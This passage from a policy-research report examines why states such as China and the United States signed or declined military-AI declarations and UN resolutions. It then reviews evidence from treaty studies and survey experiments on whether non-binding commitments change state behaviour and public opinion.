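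On 16 November 2024, less than ten weeks after the summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the statement, and Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement together (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

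China's refusal in Seoul therefore did not show that it wanted to let AI decide on nuclear use. RSIS (2025) treats the Blueprint's clause and the Lima statement as signs of the same growing concern about AI and nuclear weapons.

However, the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint also covers the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. These could include analysing data from early-warning satellites or relaying an order to a missile crew. A government could sincerely promise that a person will always decide on a launch, yet want software to do much of the analysis beforehand. The Blueprint's wording was also Western in origin, having appeared in a 2022 joint paper by the United States, Britain and France. China may have objected to the broader scope or to adopting its rivals' wording.

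#### Substance, forum or company

China did not endorse the A Coruña text even though it has no nuclear clause, which suggests that China had other objections. The clause could still have been a reason for China's refusal in 2024, because the A Coruña text was more demanding in other ways.

Some of the remaining content should have been acceptable to China. Ma Shengkun, the head of the Chinese delegation in Seoul, urged all countries, especially the major powers, to assess risks, train personnel and avoid an arms race. The Blueprint calls for much the same. But China has more freedom to decide what these aims mean when it agrees with them in a speech than when it endorses a published text that others drafted.

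China may have objected to REAIM as a forum, which would fit parts of the record. China often says that it wants AI rules made through the UN, and in December 2025 it apparently voted for a UN resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM. But China endorsed REAIM's Call to Action in 2023, so it can't have objected to the forum from the start. The UN resolution also asked for little beyond a meeting, so it is unclear whether China voted for it because it preferred the UN or because the resolution asked for less.

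Objections to the other signatories are a less convincing explanation for China's refusals. American allies dominated all three lists, including the one China joined. The Blueprint also acknowledged a US-led declaration on military AI, which may have annoyed Beijing. But the A Coruña text dropped that reference, and China still did not endorse it after the United States, its main rival, had rejected it.

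China seems to accept general principles but avoid detailed lists drafted largely by others, which is the explanation that best fits all three decisions. The Lima sentence was short, and China was one of its two authors. China may also have saved the nuclear commitment for a meeting with the American president, where it could present it as an agreement between equals. This is speculation, since no Chinese official has publicly explained the refusal.

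China suffered no visible harm from refusing. The United States still wanted a nuclear statement from it, and the REAIM summits offered endorsers no data or technology that China needed.

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States wrote its own non-binding text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It published a first version during the summit in The Hague and a revised one in November 2023. The first version included the clause on nuclear weapons that later appeared in the Seoul Blueprint, but the revised one left it out, possibly to make joining easier.

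The final declaration lists ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight of the riskiest systems by senior officials, documentation that defence personnel can audit, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also agree to release "appropriate information" on how they implement the measures and to continue discussions among themselves.

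Nearly 60 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China had not, although some reports list it as an endorser. The mistake probably arose because China endorsed a different document, the REAIM Call to Action, at the same summit where the United States presented the first version of the declaration.

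The declaration's current status is uncertain. A report by the UN secretary-general in June 2025 still included it among existing initiatives (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in the SIPRI Yearbook). The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration, but there is little public sign that it is promoting it. A declaration may lapse without any announcement if its sponsor loses interest.

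The burden of compliance does not easily explain the American absence from A Coruña, because a government that followed the earlier American declaration would have had few changes to make. Both documents include legal reviews, operator training, auditable records and tests for defined uses. The American text is firmer on some points, since its endorsers say that they "will" implement the measures, while the A Coruña text only invites states to act. The A Coruña text adds national focal points, incident reporting and possible exchange visits, but it qualifies the sharing of information and visits with a reference to national security.

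### The UN votes of 2025

The United States published no detailed reason for not signing in A Coruña, but it had explained a UN vote on military AI shortly before. In 2024 it supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which passed in committee by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 it voted against the successor resolution, which its delegation said "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

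The main practical step in the 2025 resolution was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva, open to all states. The meeting would have constrained nobody, so the American objection concerned what it might lead to. That worry matches the administration's rejection of global rules for civilian AI. It could also explain the American absence from A Coruña, where the text was presented as a step towards putting principles into operation, but this is an inference, and the quarrel with Europe may have mattered as much.

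The Assembly voted on three related resolutions in December 2025.

| Subject | For–against–abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 167–5–5 | Against | Apparently for | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI and nuclear weapons | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The United States had also voted for the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Bruun and colleagues think that the change of administration, greater geopolitical tension and objections to the wording probably all contributed to the reversal. At separate talks in Geneva, American diplomats had accepted human control and judgement as useful guidance, but denied that existing law requires them. A government with that view has reason to resist texts that others could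 cite as evidence of a legal duty.

#### Voting against a principle one has endorsed

The third resolution called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Russia and the United States were among the nine states that voted against it, according to the United Nations record. Yet in Seoul 15 months earlier, Britain, France and the United States had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

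Their votes are therefore poor evidence that they intend to hand nuclear decisions to machines. They may have disliked a majority made up of non-nuclear states making demands about their secret systems. China's abstention fits its earlier conduct, since it had accepted human control over nuclear decisions themselves but not over everything around them.

RSIS argues that the A Coruña text omits nuclear weapons because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and points out that all of them opposed the resolution or abstained. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint, so at least four nuclear-armed states had accepted a condition of this kind in a voluntary text that they could help to shape.

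### Can middle powers carry the work on?

RSIS argues that REAIM can survive without the two strongest military powers because middle powers started it and can keep leading it. REAIM's influence at the UN supports this argument. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both resolutions on military AI, and the second won 167 votes even after the United States turned against it. In October 2026, the UN announced a new initiative on military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

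The remaining endorsers also include countries with large or experienced armed forces, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine. If they write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, any manufacturer that wants to sell to them will have to comply, wherever it is based. Bower's study of landmines found that a standard can influence the weapons of a great power that rejected it. But that standard was a binding treaty with far more members, so a page of recommendations probably has less influence.

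The opposing view is that restraint without the great powers is either pointless or dangerous for those who practise it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each would like responsible limits, but none wants to limit itself while its adversaries do not. He made this point while defending the summit, and it explains fairly well why a frontline state might hesitate.

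This objection is stronger for some parts of the A Coruña text than for others. Proper testing and audit trails make an army's own weapons more reliable, so a state benefits from them even if its enemies do not use them. They may slow an army down, but software that misidentifies a target also harms the army using it. A limit on what AI may decide in combat is harder for a state to keep alone, because an opponent that ignores it may be able to act faster.

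Measures to prevent accidental escalation need both sides to take part. The text suggests crisis-communication arrangements, but South Korea endorsed it without North Korea, Ukraine without Russia, Pakistan without India, and Japan without China. Greece and Türkiye are a rare pair of rivals that both joined. Because the United States and China did not, this part of the text has almost no effect on the conflicts most likely to involve advanced military AI, and a short bilateral statement like the one in Lima probably does more.

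The middle powers also struggled to sustain their own programme. The expert commission set up by the first summit made five core recommendations in 2025. RSIS found that the A Coruña text included only two of them, leaving out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The A Coruña summit ended without naming a host for a fourth summit.

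Moving all the talks to a forum that includes the great powers would not solve the problem. The secretary-general's report records a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive talks. But the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons have included the United States, China and Russia for more than a decade, and they proceed by consensus. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that American and Russian opposition weakened the outcome there in November 2026 to an agreement to keep talking. In A Coruña, the other states could publish a more specific text even if the great powers declined to sign it.

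## Statistical comparisons of signers and non-signers

States choose whether to sign, and their reasons for choosing also affect what they do afterwards. Differences between signers and non-signers may therefore reflect those reasons rather than the effect of signing, so comparing many states does not fully overcome the limits of case histories.

### How a useless declaration can look effective

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 states can endorse a declaration on inspecting DNA-synthesis laboratories. Half have few laboratories, so inspections cost them little, and the other half have many. Two years later, a researcher counts the states that carry out inspections.

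| | Signers that inspect | Non-signers that inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost states | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| High-cost states | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All states | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

Signers are more than twice as likely as non-signers to inspect, a gap of 36 percentage points. This gap is entirely a selection effect, because most low-cost states, which inspect more often, signed the declaration and most high-cost states did not. Within each cost group, signers and non-signers inspect at the same rate, so the declaration did not change whether states inspect.

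A researcher who can measure the cost of inspections can compare states with similar costs, as in the first two rows. Adjusting for something nobody can measure, such as how much a government cares about the subject, is much harder.

Selection can also make an agreement look worse than it is. States that join human rights treaties appear more likely to commit abuses than states that don't. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argued that this probably reflects which states join, not what the treaties do to them. States that refuse to sign a declaration because they want a stronger one could similarly hide some of its benefit if they behave well, because they would raise the average for non-signers.

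### Easy promises and high compliance

In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states usually comply with their agreements, although hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose their agreements, and mostly choose ones that require little of them.

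They compared this to a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

A treaty's depth is how much change it requires. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each gains by cheating, and the other can punish it by abandoning the deal for a time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Although the exact figures depend on the assumptions, deeper agreements need stronger punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating.

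Declarations carry no penalty for breaking them, so on this argument states will keep deep promises only if they have other reasons to. The argument is strongest for promises that each state would like to break while others keep them. It matters less for promises such as using a shared format for reporting AI incidents, because a state gains little by using its own format.

Research groups based at the University of Toronto select commitments from each G7 and G20 summit and give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure, then convert the averages into percentages. A government that partly complies with every commitment therefore scores 50%, the same as one that fully complies with half and fails on the rest. A high score on an AI or digital commitment may only mean that it was easy to keep. The scores also can't be used to compare signers with non-signers,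 because all the members adopted the commitments together.

### Whether agreements constrain states or screen them

The most careful debate about selection effects concerns a binding rule, Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. They cannot formally withdraw, but the IMF does not directly reward governments for accepting or punish them for staying out. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

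Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the improvement came before governments signed. In the roughly four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged members to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

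Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. To correct for it, she modelled the decision to sign and the decision to restrict payments together. If governments that were unexpectedly willing to sign were also unexpectedly unlikely to impose restrictions, something unmeasured, such as a commitment to open markets, probably explained both. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on. Self-selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method. Von Stein concluded that the article mainly screens governments, by admitting those that would have complied anyway, and does little to constrain them.

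Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that an agreement can both attract governments that already intend to comply and help keep them compliant. A government that signs in good faith may be tempted to restrict payments in a later crisis, and its promise may help it resist. Governments may also have removed restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty also caused some of the improvement seen before signing.

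They also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates from this kind of model unreliable. When they removed only the correction for selection, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose from 12.9 to just 16.4 points. Most of the difference from the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how the model handled the passage of time.

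Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar non-signatory. They divided the data into six-year periods, 66 in which a country signed and 1,634 in which none did. They found good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66. To capture political will, they included whether a country allowed capital to move freely, belonged to the world trade system and was democratic. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their matches (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

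Matching works only if the researchers have measured everything important that affects both signing and behaviour. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, tested this with simulated data in which they knew the true effect and hid one such factor. Matching overestimated the effect by 41% to 145%. They also reanalysed the IMF data with a model that allows for hidden factors but relies less on rigid statistical assumptions than von Stein's does.

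| Study | Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original study | Adjusts for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | Models signing and behaviour together | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models both, with looser assumptions | 6 points for signatories, lasting about a decade |

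The last estimate is probably the best of the four, and it partly supports both sides. Signing had a real and lasting but small effect, about an eighth of the raw 50-point gap between signatories and others. Braumoeller and colleagues also estimated that non-signatories would have become 10.5 points less likely to impose restrictions if they had signed, so the governments that stayed out were those whose behaviour would have changed most.

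Estimates from four analyses of much the same data ranged from almost nothing to 27 points, which is a reason to be wary of any single figure. In a later review, Simmons described the available methods for dealing with selection as "highly imperfect".

A declaration probably screens and constrains its signers less than the IMF's Article VIII did. The IMF discouraged governments from signing before they were ready, while summit hosts usually want as many signers as possible. Governments can also withdraw from a declaration at any time.

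### The coal alliance

The Powering Past Coal Alliance is closer to an AI declaration because its founding text is non-binding. Britain and Canada launched it in 2017. Members promise to phase out "unabated" coal plants, meaning those that do not capture their carbon dioxide, and to build no new ones.

In *Prospects for powering past coal*, Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) examined the first 30 countries to join the Powering Past Coal Alliance. Fifteen had no coal plants, and Belgium had already closed its own. The 30 countries and the states, provinces and cities that had joined had 4.4% of the world's coal power capacity. Most of the members with plants promised to close them at about the age when coal plants normally close.

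Jewell and colleagues estimated that the pledges would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 150 times as much over their remaining lives. The estimate of avoided emissions depends on how long plants would otherwise have run, and its widest plausible range is 0.1 to 4.5 billion tonnes. The Netherlands was the clearest exception to the pattern of easy promises, because it promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015.

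Jewell and colleagues compared members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance with non-members, using 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 of which had joined. They tested 11 characteristics. The simplest model that fitted well used only two, a low share of coal in the electricity supply and a transparent government with little corruption. Wealthier countries were also more likely to join. Countries joined when leaving coal cost little and they had the capacity to manage it. Air pollution did not explain membership, although countries with dirtier air had more to gain from closing plants.

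Among the 18 largest coal users, the model gave only Australia, Germany, Japan, Spain and the United States more than a 5% chance of joining. *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) lists Germany, Spain and the United States as members, but not Australia or Japan. It also lists South Korea, which was not among the five. Cost and capacity therefore seem a useful but imperfect guide to who will join.

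By 2026 the alliance had 65 national governments, but their countries produced only 11% of the world's coal power, and China and India had not joined. *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023) combined the statistical model of joining with a model of the world's energy system and estimated the chance of every country joining at under 5%.

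They also found a weakness in the promise, which covers only electricity. In one scenario, most countries joined and their power stations burned less coal, which made coal cheaper for other users. For every unit of coal that power stations gave up, these users burned an extra 0.54 units. At least 85% of this increase happened inside member countries, in sectors such as industry and fuel production. A government could therefore keep its promise while its country's total coal use fell by much less than its power stations' use.

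#### Do members do better?

Hoppe and Scheewel compared ten large members with ten large non-members from 2017 to 2025. Coal's share of electricity fell by an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year in the members and 0.3 in the non-members. This simple comparison has the same fault as the one in the invented table, because members started with less coal and better-functioning governments, and both characteristics predict joining.

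The comparison also starts in 2017 for every country, including those that joined later, so it counts some changes from before membership as effects of the alliance. Joining in 2019 did not speed up Germany's exit from coal. A national commission had already proposed ending coal power by 2038, and parliament adopted that date in 2020, even though the alliance's deadline for rich countries was 2030.

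Morocco is better evidence that joining can matter. When it joined in 2023, it got more than 60% of its electricity from coal and had no date for ending coal power, so it was not simply announcing something it had already decided to do. Two years later it promised to end coal power by 2040 if it received enough international support, and experts attributed the promise directly to its membership. However, the promise is conditional, and one country cannot establish an average effect. By contrast, the latest national climate plans of two other members, New Zealand and Norway, do not mention phasing out coal.

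### Bank rules that outsiders adopted

The alliance's members had mostly chosen an easy promise. The Basel Accord of 1988, which sets the minimum capital that banks must hold to absorb losses, is a different kind of case. About a dozen rich countries negotiated it, and more than 100 had implemented it by the late 1990s, although, as Quillin points out, nobody enforced it or campaigned systematically for others to join.

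Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, studied why countries implemented the Basel Accord, using data on 107 of them. Market forces explained part of the pattern. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement the rules. There was some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely. Countries that had suffered banking crises were also less likely to adopt the rules, though one would expect the opposite if governments had learned from those crises that they needed safer banks.

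Market pressure can come from foreign governments, which control access to their markets. According to *Do Markets Enhance Convergence on International Standards?*, regulators in South Korea and Taiwan adopted the Accord mainly because they feared that other countries would close their markets to banks that did not comply. The regulators then had to make domestic banks comply.

Jones and Zeitz add that regulators outside the Basel Committee adopt its rules because designing rules from scratch is difficult and expensive, and because a regulator that followed international practice is harder to blame for a crisis. A University of Oxford project studied more than 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee, using statistical models that allow one country's decision to influence another's. Its researchers argue that the rules spread more through particular links between banks and regulators in different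 countries than through a country's general openness to the world economy.

Later versions of the Basel agreement also spread widely. In a 2015 survey, 90 of 100 non-member jurisdictions were implementing or preparing to implement parts of the second agreement. The United States, its main promoter, had not implemented it before the 2008 financial crisis. The US position in the talks poorly predicted what it would do, and many countries that took no part in them did more to implement the agreement.

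This is the best statistical evidence that states can converge on the substance of a non-binding text without having endorsed it. But a state can adopt the rules without achieving their purpose, because its regulator can let banks meet the formal requirements while they remain short of real capital. The studies also explain only which countries adopted the rules, not whether their banks became safer as a result.

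The Basel rules also spread under unusual pressure. A bank that wants to operate abroad needs permission from foreign regulators, who can ask what rules it follows at home. An AI declaration might spread the same way if large markets admitted only models that had passed certain tests. Without such a condition, a state that refused to sign has much less reason to adopt the declaration's rules.

### Evidence from treaties

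In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of studies that measure what treaties achieve. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, over ten years the team searched 11 databases, examined 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They combined the results of the 82 stronger studies.

Treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for trade and finance treaties, which have consistently worked. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

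The review also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and changing norms than through slow legal processes. Declarations have no enforcement, but they can create social pressure too, so being non-binding may weaken them less than one would expect.

The result is also hard to apply to declarations because treaties often set more demanding goals, so a treaty that misses its goal may still change more than a declaration that meets its own. The review also covers only treaties that somebody had evaluated, which may differ from the rest. Its average is therefore a reason to doubt confident claims that AI declarations work, but not an estimate of their effect.

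### How to measure the effect of an AI declaration

Ideally, researchers would choose at random which governments could sign, as they choose who gets the drug in a drug trial, but no host would agree to that. A host could, however, randomise something smaller, such as the order in which its diplomats approached undecided governments. Researchers could then compare the governments approached early with those still waiting.

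Researchers could also look for governments that did not sign for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, elections might happen to leave some countries with caretaker governments that have no authority to sign during a summit. Comparing these countries with similar ones that could sign would remove much of the selection effect, but not all of it, because a caretaker government's limited authority may also slow its passage of AI rules.

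A more practical method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of signatories requiring safety tests for AI models rises from 30% to 50% after a declaration, while the share of non-signatories rises from 10% to 20%. The estimated effect is (50 − 30) − (20 − 10), or 10 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the declaration. Researchers must check several earlier years because, as in the IMF data, future signatories may have begun to improve long before they signed.

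Studies could also compare progress on the measures a declaration asks for with progress on AI rules it does not mention. If signers adopt the requested tests sooner than non-signers but move no faster on the other rules, general enthusiasm for regulation is a less likely explanation for the difference.

Researchers also need to separate whether a policy works from whether an agreement led governments to adopt it, since people often confuse the two. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* points out that evidence that anti-smoking measures work is not evidence that the tobacco treaty caused governments to adopt them. Likewise, a study showing that pre-release testing makes AI safer would not show whether a declaration led any government to require it.

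#### Why existing data are not enough

The lists of signatories are public, but there appears to be no dataset that combines them with the other information a statistical comparison needs: which governments were invited, why each non-signer stayed out, and what each government did about every request in the text before and after the declaration. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies that could supply part of this, but a policy's existence does not show that anyone carries it out.

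Some declarations, such as the one from New Delhi, ask for so little that there is hardly any conduct that would count as compliance. The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is more specific. But very few countries have companies that build the most advanced models, so most governments could pass a law on testing without affecting anyone.

There are also too few states for a simple comparison to detect a modest effect reliably. Suppose that 20% of non-signatories require safety tests and a declaration raises the share among signatories to 30%. A simple comparison would need about 290 states in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, but the UN has only 193 members. If the declaration raised the share to 50%, about 36 states in each group would be enough. The nine states that joined the Paris Call of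 November 2026 are too few to detect even that effect reliably. Following the same states for many years would help, but less than adding the same number of independent observations, because a country's policy usually changes little from one year to the next.

The two latest texts are only weeks or months old, so researchers could still record what governments already required when they signed or declined to sign. That information would be much harder to reconstruct in 2030.

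## Survey experiments on the public cost of refusing

Researchers can't randomize which governments sign a declaration, but they can randomize what voters read about their government. In a typical survey experiment, some respondents read that their government made a commitment and kept it, some that it broke the commitment, and some that it never made one. Because the versions are assigned at random, researchers can attribute a large enough difference between the groups' answers to the text. They usually ask whether respondents approve of what the government did, or which policy it should adopt next.

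This design avoids the selection effects that can bias comparisons of states. But it can measure only criticism at home, which is one of the five possible costs of refusing.

### Breaking a promise and never making one

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used surveys about military threats to provide the first direct evidence of *audience costs*, the support that leaders lose at home when they break a public commitment. Respondents punished presidents who threatened force and then backed down. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was clearest among politically active citizens.

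A government that never signs has no promise to break, so it should lose less approval at home by refusing than by signing and reneging. Suppose a government loses *D* points of approval for not doing what a declaration asks, *I* points for breaking its word, and *R* points for refusing to sign. If it does nothing the declaration asks, it loses *D* + *R* after refusing and *D* + *I* after signing. Refusing therefore loses it less approval whenever *R* is smaller than *I*, however much the public likes the policy.

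*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) is the nearest test, though it concerns war rather than declarations. In 2014, 2,226 Americans recruited online read about a country invading its neighbour. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and then either kept or broke that commitment. Some respondents also read that a president who changed course had received new information and that military experts agreed with the decision.

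| What the president said first | What the president did | Approval | Approval if new information explained the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

The United States stayed out of the war in both the first and last rows, but approval was 22 points lower when the president had threatened to go in. This fits the prediction that leaders lose more public approval by breaking a commitment than by never making one.

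### How much of the penalty is for inconsistency

Some of those 22 points may reflect disapproval of the threat itself rather than of the broken promise. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that the public can punish a leader for being inconsistent and also for threatening force at all, a penalty they call a "belligerence cost". Their experiment separated the two, and they concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

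The figures in the table allow a rough version of the same separation, if we assume that the public dislikes both kinds of reversal equally. The president who backed out had also made a threat, so the 22-point loss is the penalty for inconsistency plus any dislike of threats. Among presidents who sent troops, the consistent one had made the threat, so the 12-point gap (53 minus 41) is the penalty for inconsistency minus that dislike. Together, these give 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for the threat.

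That estimate is fragile. A 2021 replication by other researchers, reported in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), again found a penalty for backing out, but none for sending troops after promising to stay out. On the same assumption, this result would mean that inconsistency accounts for only half the penalty for backing out. Signing a declaration threatens nobody, so a government that signs and reneges should face only the inconsistency part of the penalty.

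Researchers also disagree about why the public minds. Levy and colleagues found that concern about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the disapproval, more than doubts about the president's competence did. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports nearly the opposite. It describes a later study, which its writer conducted with Nicholas Sambanis, in which people cared more about whether the leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. If competence matters most, a refusal should do the most damage when it looks like a blunder.

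#### Excuses and changes of mind

New information can make backing out of a commitment more popular than never making it. A president who threatened force and then held back on expert advice had 65% approval, 14 points more than one who had stayed out from the start. AI changes so quickly that a government could nearly always find new information to cite, which weakens the case for expecting voters to enforce an AI declaration.

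States that refuse to sign can also change their minds with little public backlash. In the original study, a president lost 12 points by going to war after promising not to, but new information removed nearly all of that loss. The replication found no measurable loss. Endorsing a declaration after first refusing it is a much milder reversal. A new leader who does so, like those who took the United States into the Paris and Christchurch Calls, has not broken a personal promise.

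### What refusing does to support for the policy

A refusal may also affect what voters want their government to do next. Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, studied this using the Paris Agreement on climate change. Paris is a treaty, but each country sets its own emissions target and faces no specified penalty for missing it, so in that respect it resembles a non-binding declaration.

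Their first experiment, in late 2018, had 2,230 American respondents. One group read that in 2021 the United States joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. The other read that the country announced it would not join and made no pledge. Both groups then compared three policies: a 25% cut that would add $32 a month to household energy costs, a 10% cut that would add $10, and no new laws. A later experiment with 1,248 people changed the size of the pledge to 10% or 30%.

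| Share of respondents preferring | US refused to join | Pledged 10% | Pledged 25% | Pledged 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% cut over no action | 64% | 76% | 78% | 69% |
| A 25% cut over a 10% cut | 36% | 28% | 65% | 57% |
| A 10% cut over no action | 74% | 84% | 75% | 71% |

Joining with a 25% pledge raised support for the 25% cut over doing nothing by 14 points, and over the smaller cut by 29 points. The first effect was largest among Republicans, at 19 points, though their party was more sceptical of climate policy. That effect also barely changed when Tingley and Tomz varied the monthly cost from $16 to $128 in another experiment.

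These results make two reasons for refusing look more sincere. Signing can strengthen public demand for the policy, which gives a government that wants to stay free to set its own policy a further reason not to sign. A government that wants a stronger text has some grounds for thinking that a weak one reduces pressure for further action, since a 10% pledge cut support for the more ambitious policy from 36% to 28%. But the same pledge made people more willing to do something instead of nothing, so whether a weak text helps depends on which choice the government faces.

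The study does not show that voters punish a government for refusing. It measured support for policies, not approval of the decision to stay out, and even after a refusal, 64% wanted the 25% cut. Every group read about the agreement, so the results cannot show how much of the gap arose because joining raised support and how much because refusing lowered it.

The wording probably also enlarged the effect. When respondents in the pledge group chose between policies, the survey reminded them which ones would "honor" the pledge and which would "violate" it. Voters rarely get such a reminder, and one would be hard to write for a text as undemanding as New Delhi's.

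#### Whether legal force matters to the public

Tingley and Tomz told a random subset of respondents that the Paris Agreement specifies no legal or economic penalties, but this made no difference to respondents' answers. The result is encouraging for supporters of non-binding texts, because it suggests that people may value keeping a promise whether or not anyone can enforce it. But respondents may have already assumed that the agreement was voluntary, or expected other countries to retaliate anyway. The experiment also varied only what people read about penalties, not whether the pledge was legally binding.

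### Criticism from abroad

The host of a declaration, or its other signatories, may criticise a state that stays out. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested how Americans respond to foreign criticism over the Paris Agreement. All 2,884 people in the main experiment read that the United States had joined and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Each then read that it had done nothing, cut emissions by 5%, or met the pledge in full. Half also read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

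Criticism had a large effect only on approval of partial compliance, a 5% cut, which fell from 64% to 42%. Approval of doing nothing fell one point from an already low 17%, and approval of full compliance fell from 73% to 70%. If other countries criticised the United States only when it fell short, moving from partial to full compliance would raise the government's approval by about 30 points, compared with 9 if they kept quiet.

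The government's reply mattered more than who was criticising. An apology with a promise to do better reduced the 22-point loss to 8 points, whereas telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16 on average. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats. In a fourth experiment, criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries.

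The 22-point loss can't be assumed to apply to a state that refuses to sign, because the critics in these scenarios accused the United States of breaking its promises, and a state that never joined can reply that it made none. A survey experiment on a hypothetical agreement to ban explosive weapons provides more direct evidence. Praise from other countries increased public support for joining, but shaming did not. A host that wants to persuade a reluctant democracy to sign may therefore do better to praise the states that sign than to condemn those that refuse.

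Refusing to sign might also discourage the public in countries that did sign. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested whether broken commitments abroad weaken public support, giving about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States different information about how other countries were behaving. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*. Refusals abroad may also have little effect on support, but the experiment did not test them.

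### Public opinion on AI rules

Recent experiments on AI measure what people think of the policies (*D* in the calculation above), but not what they think of refusing an agreement. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

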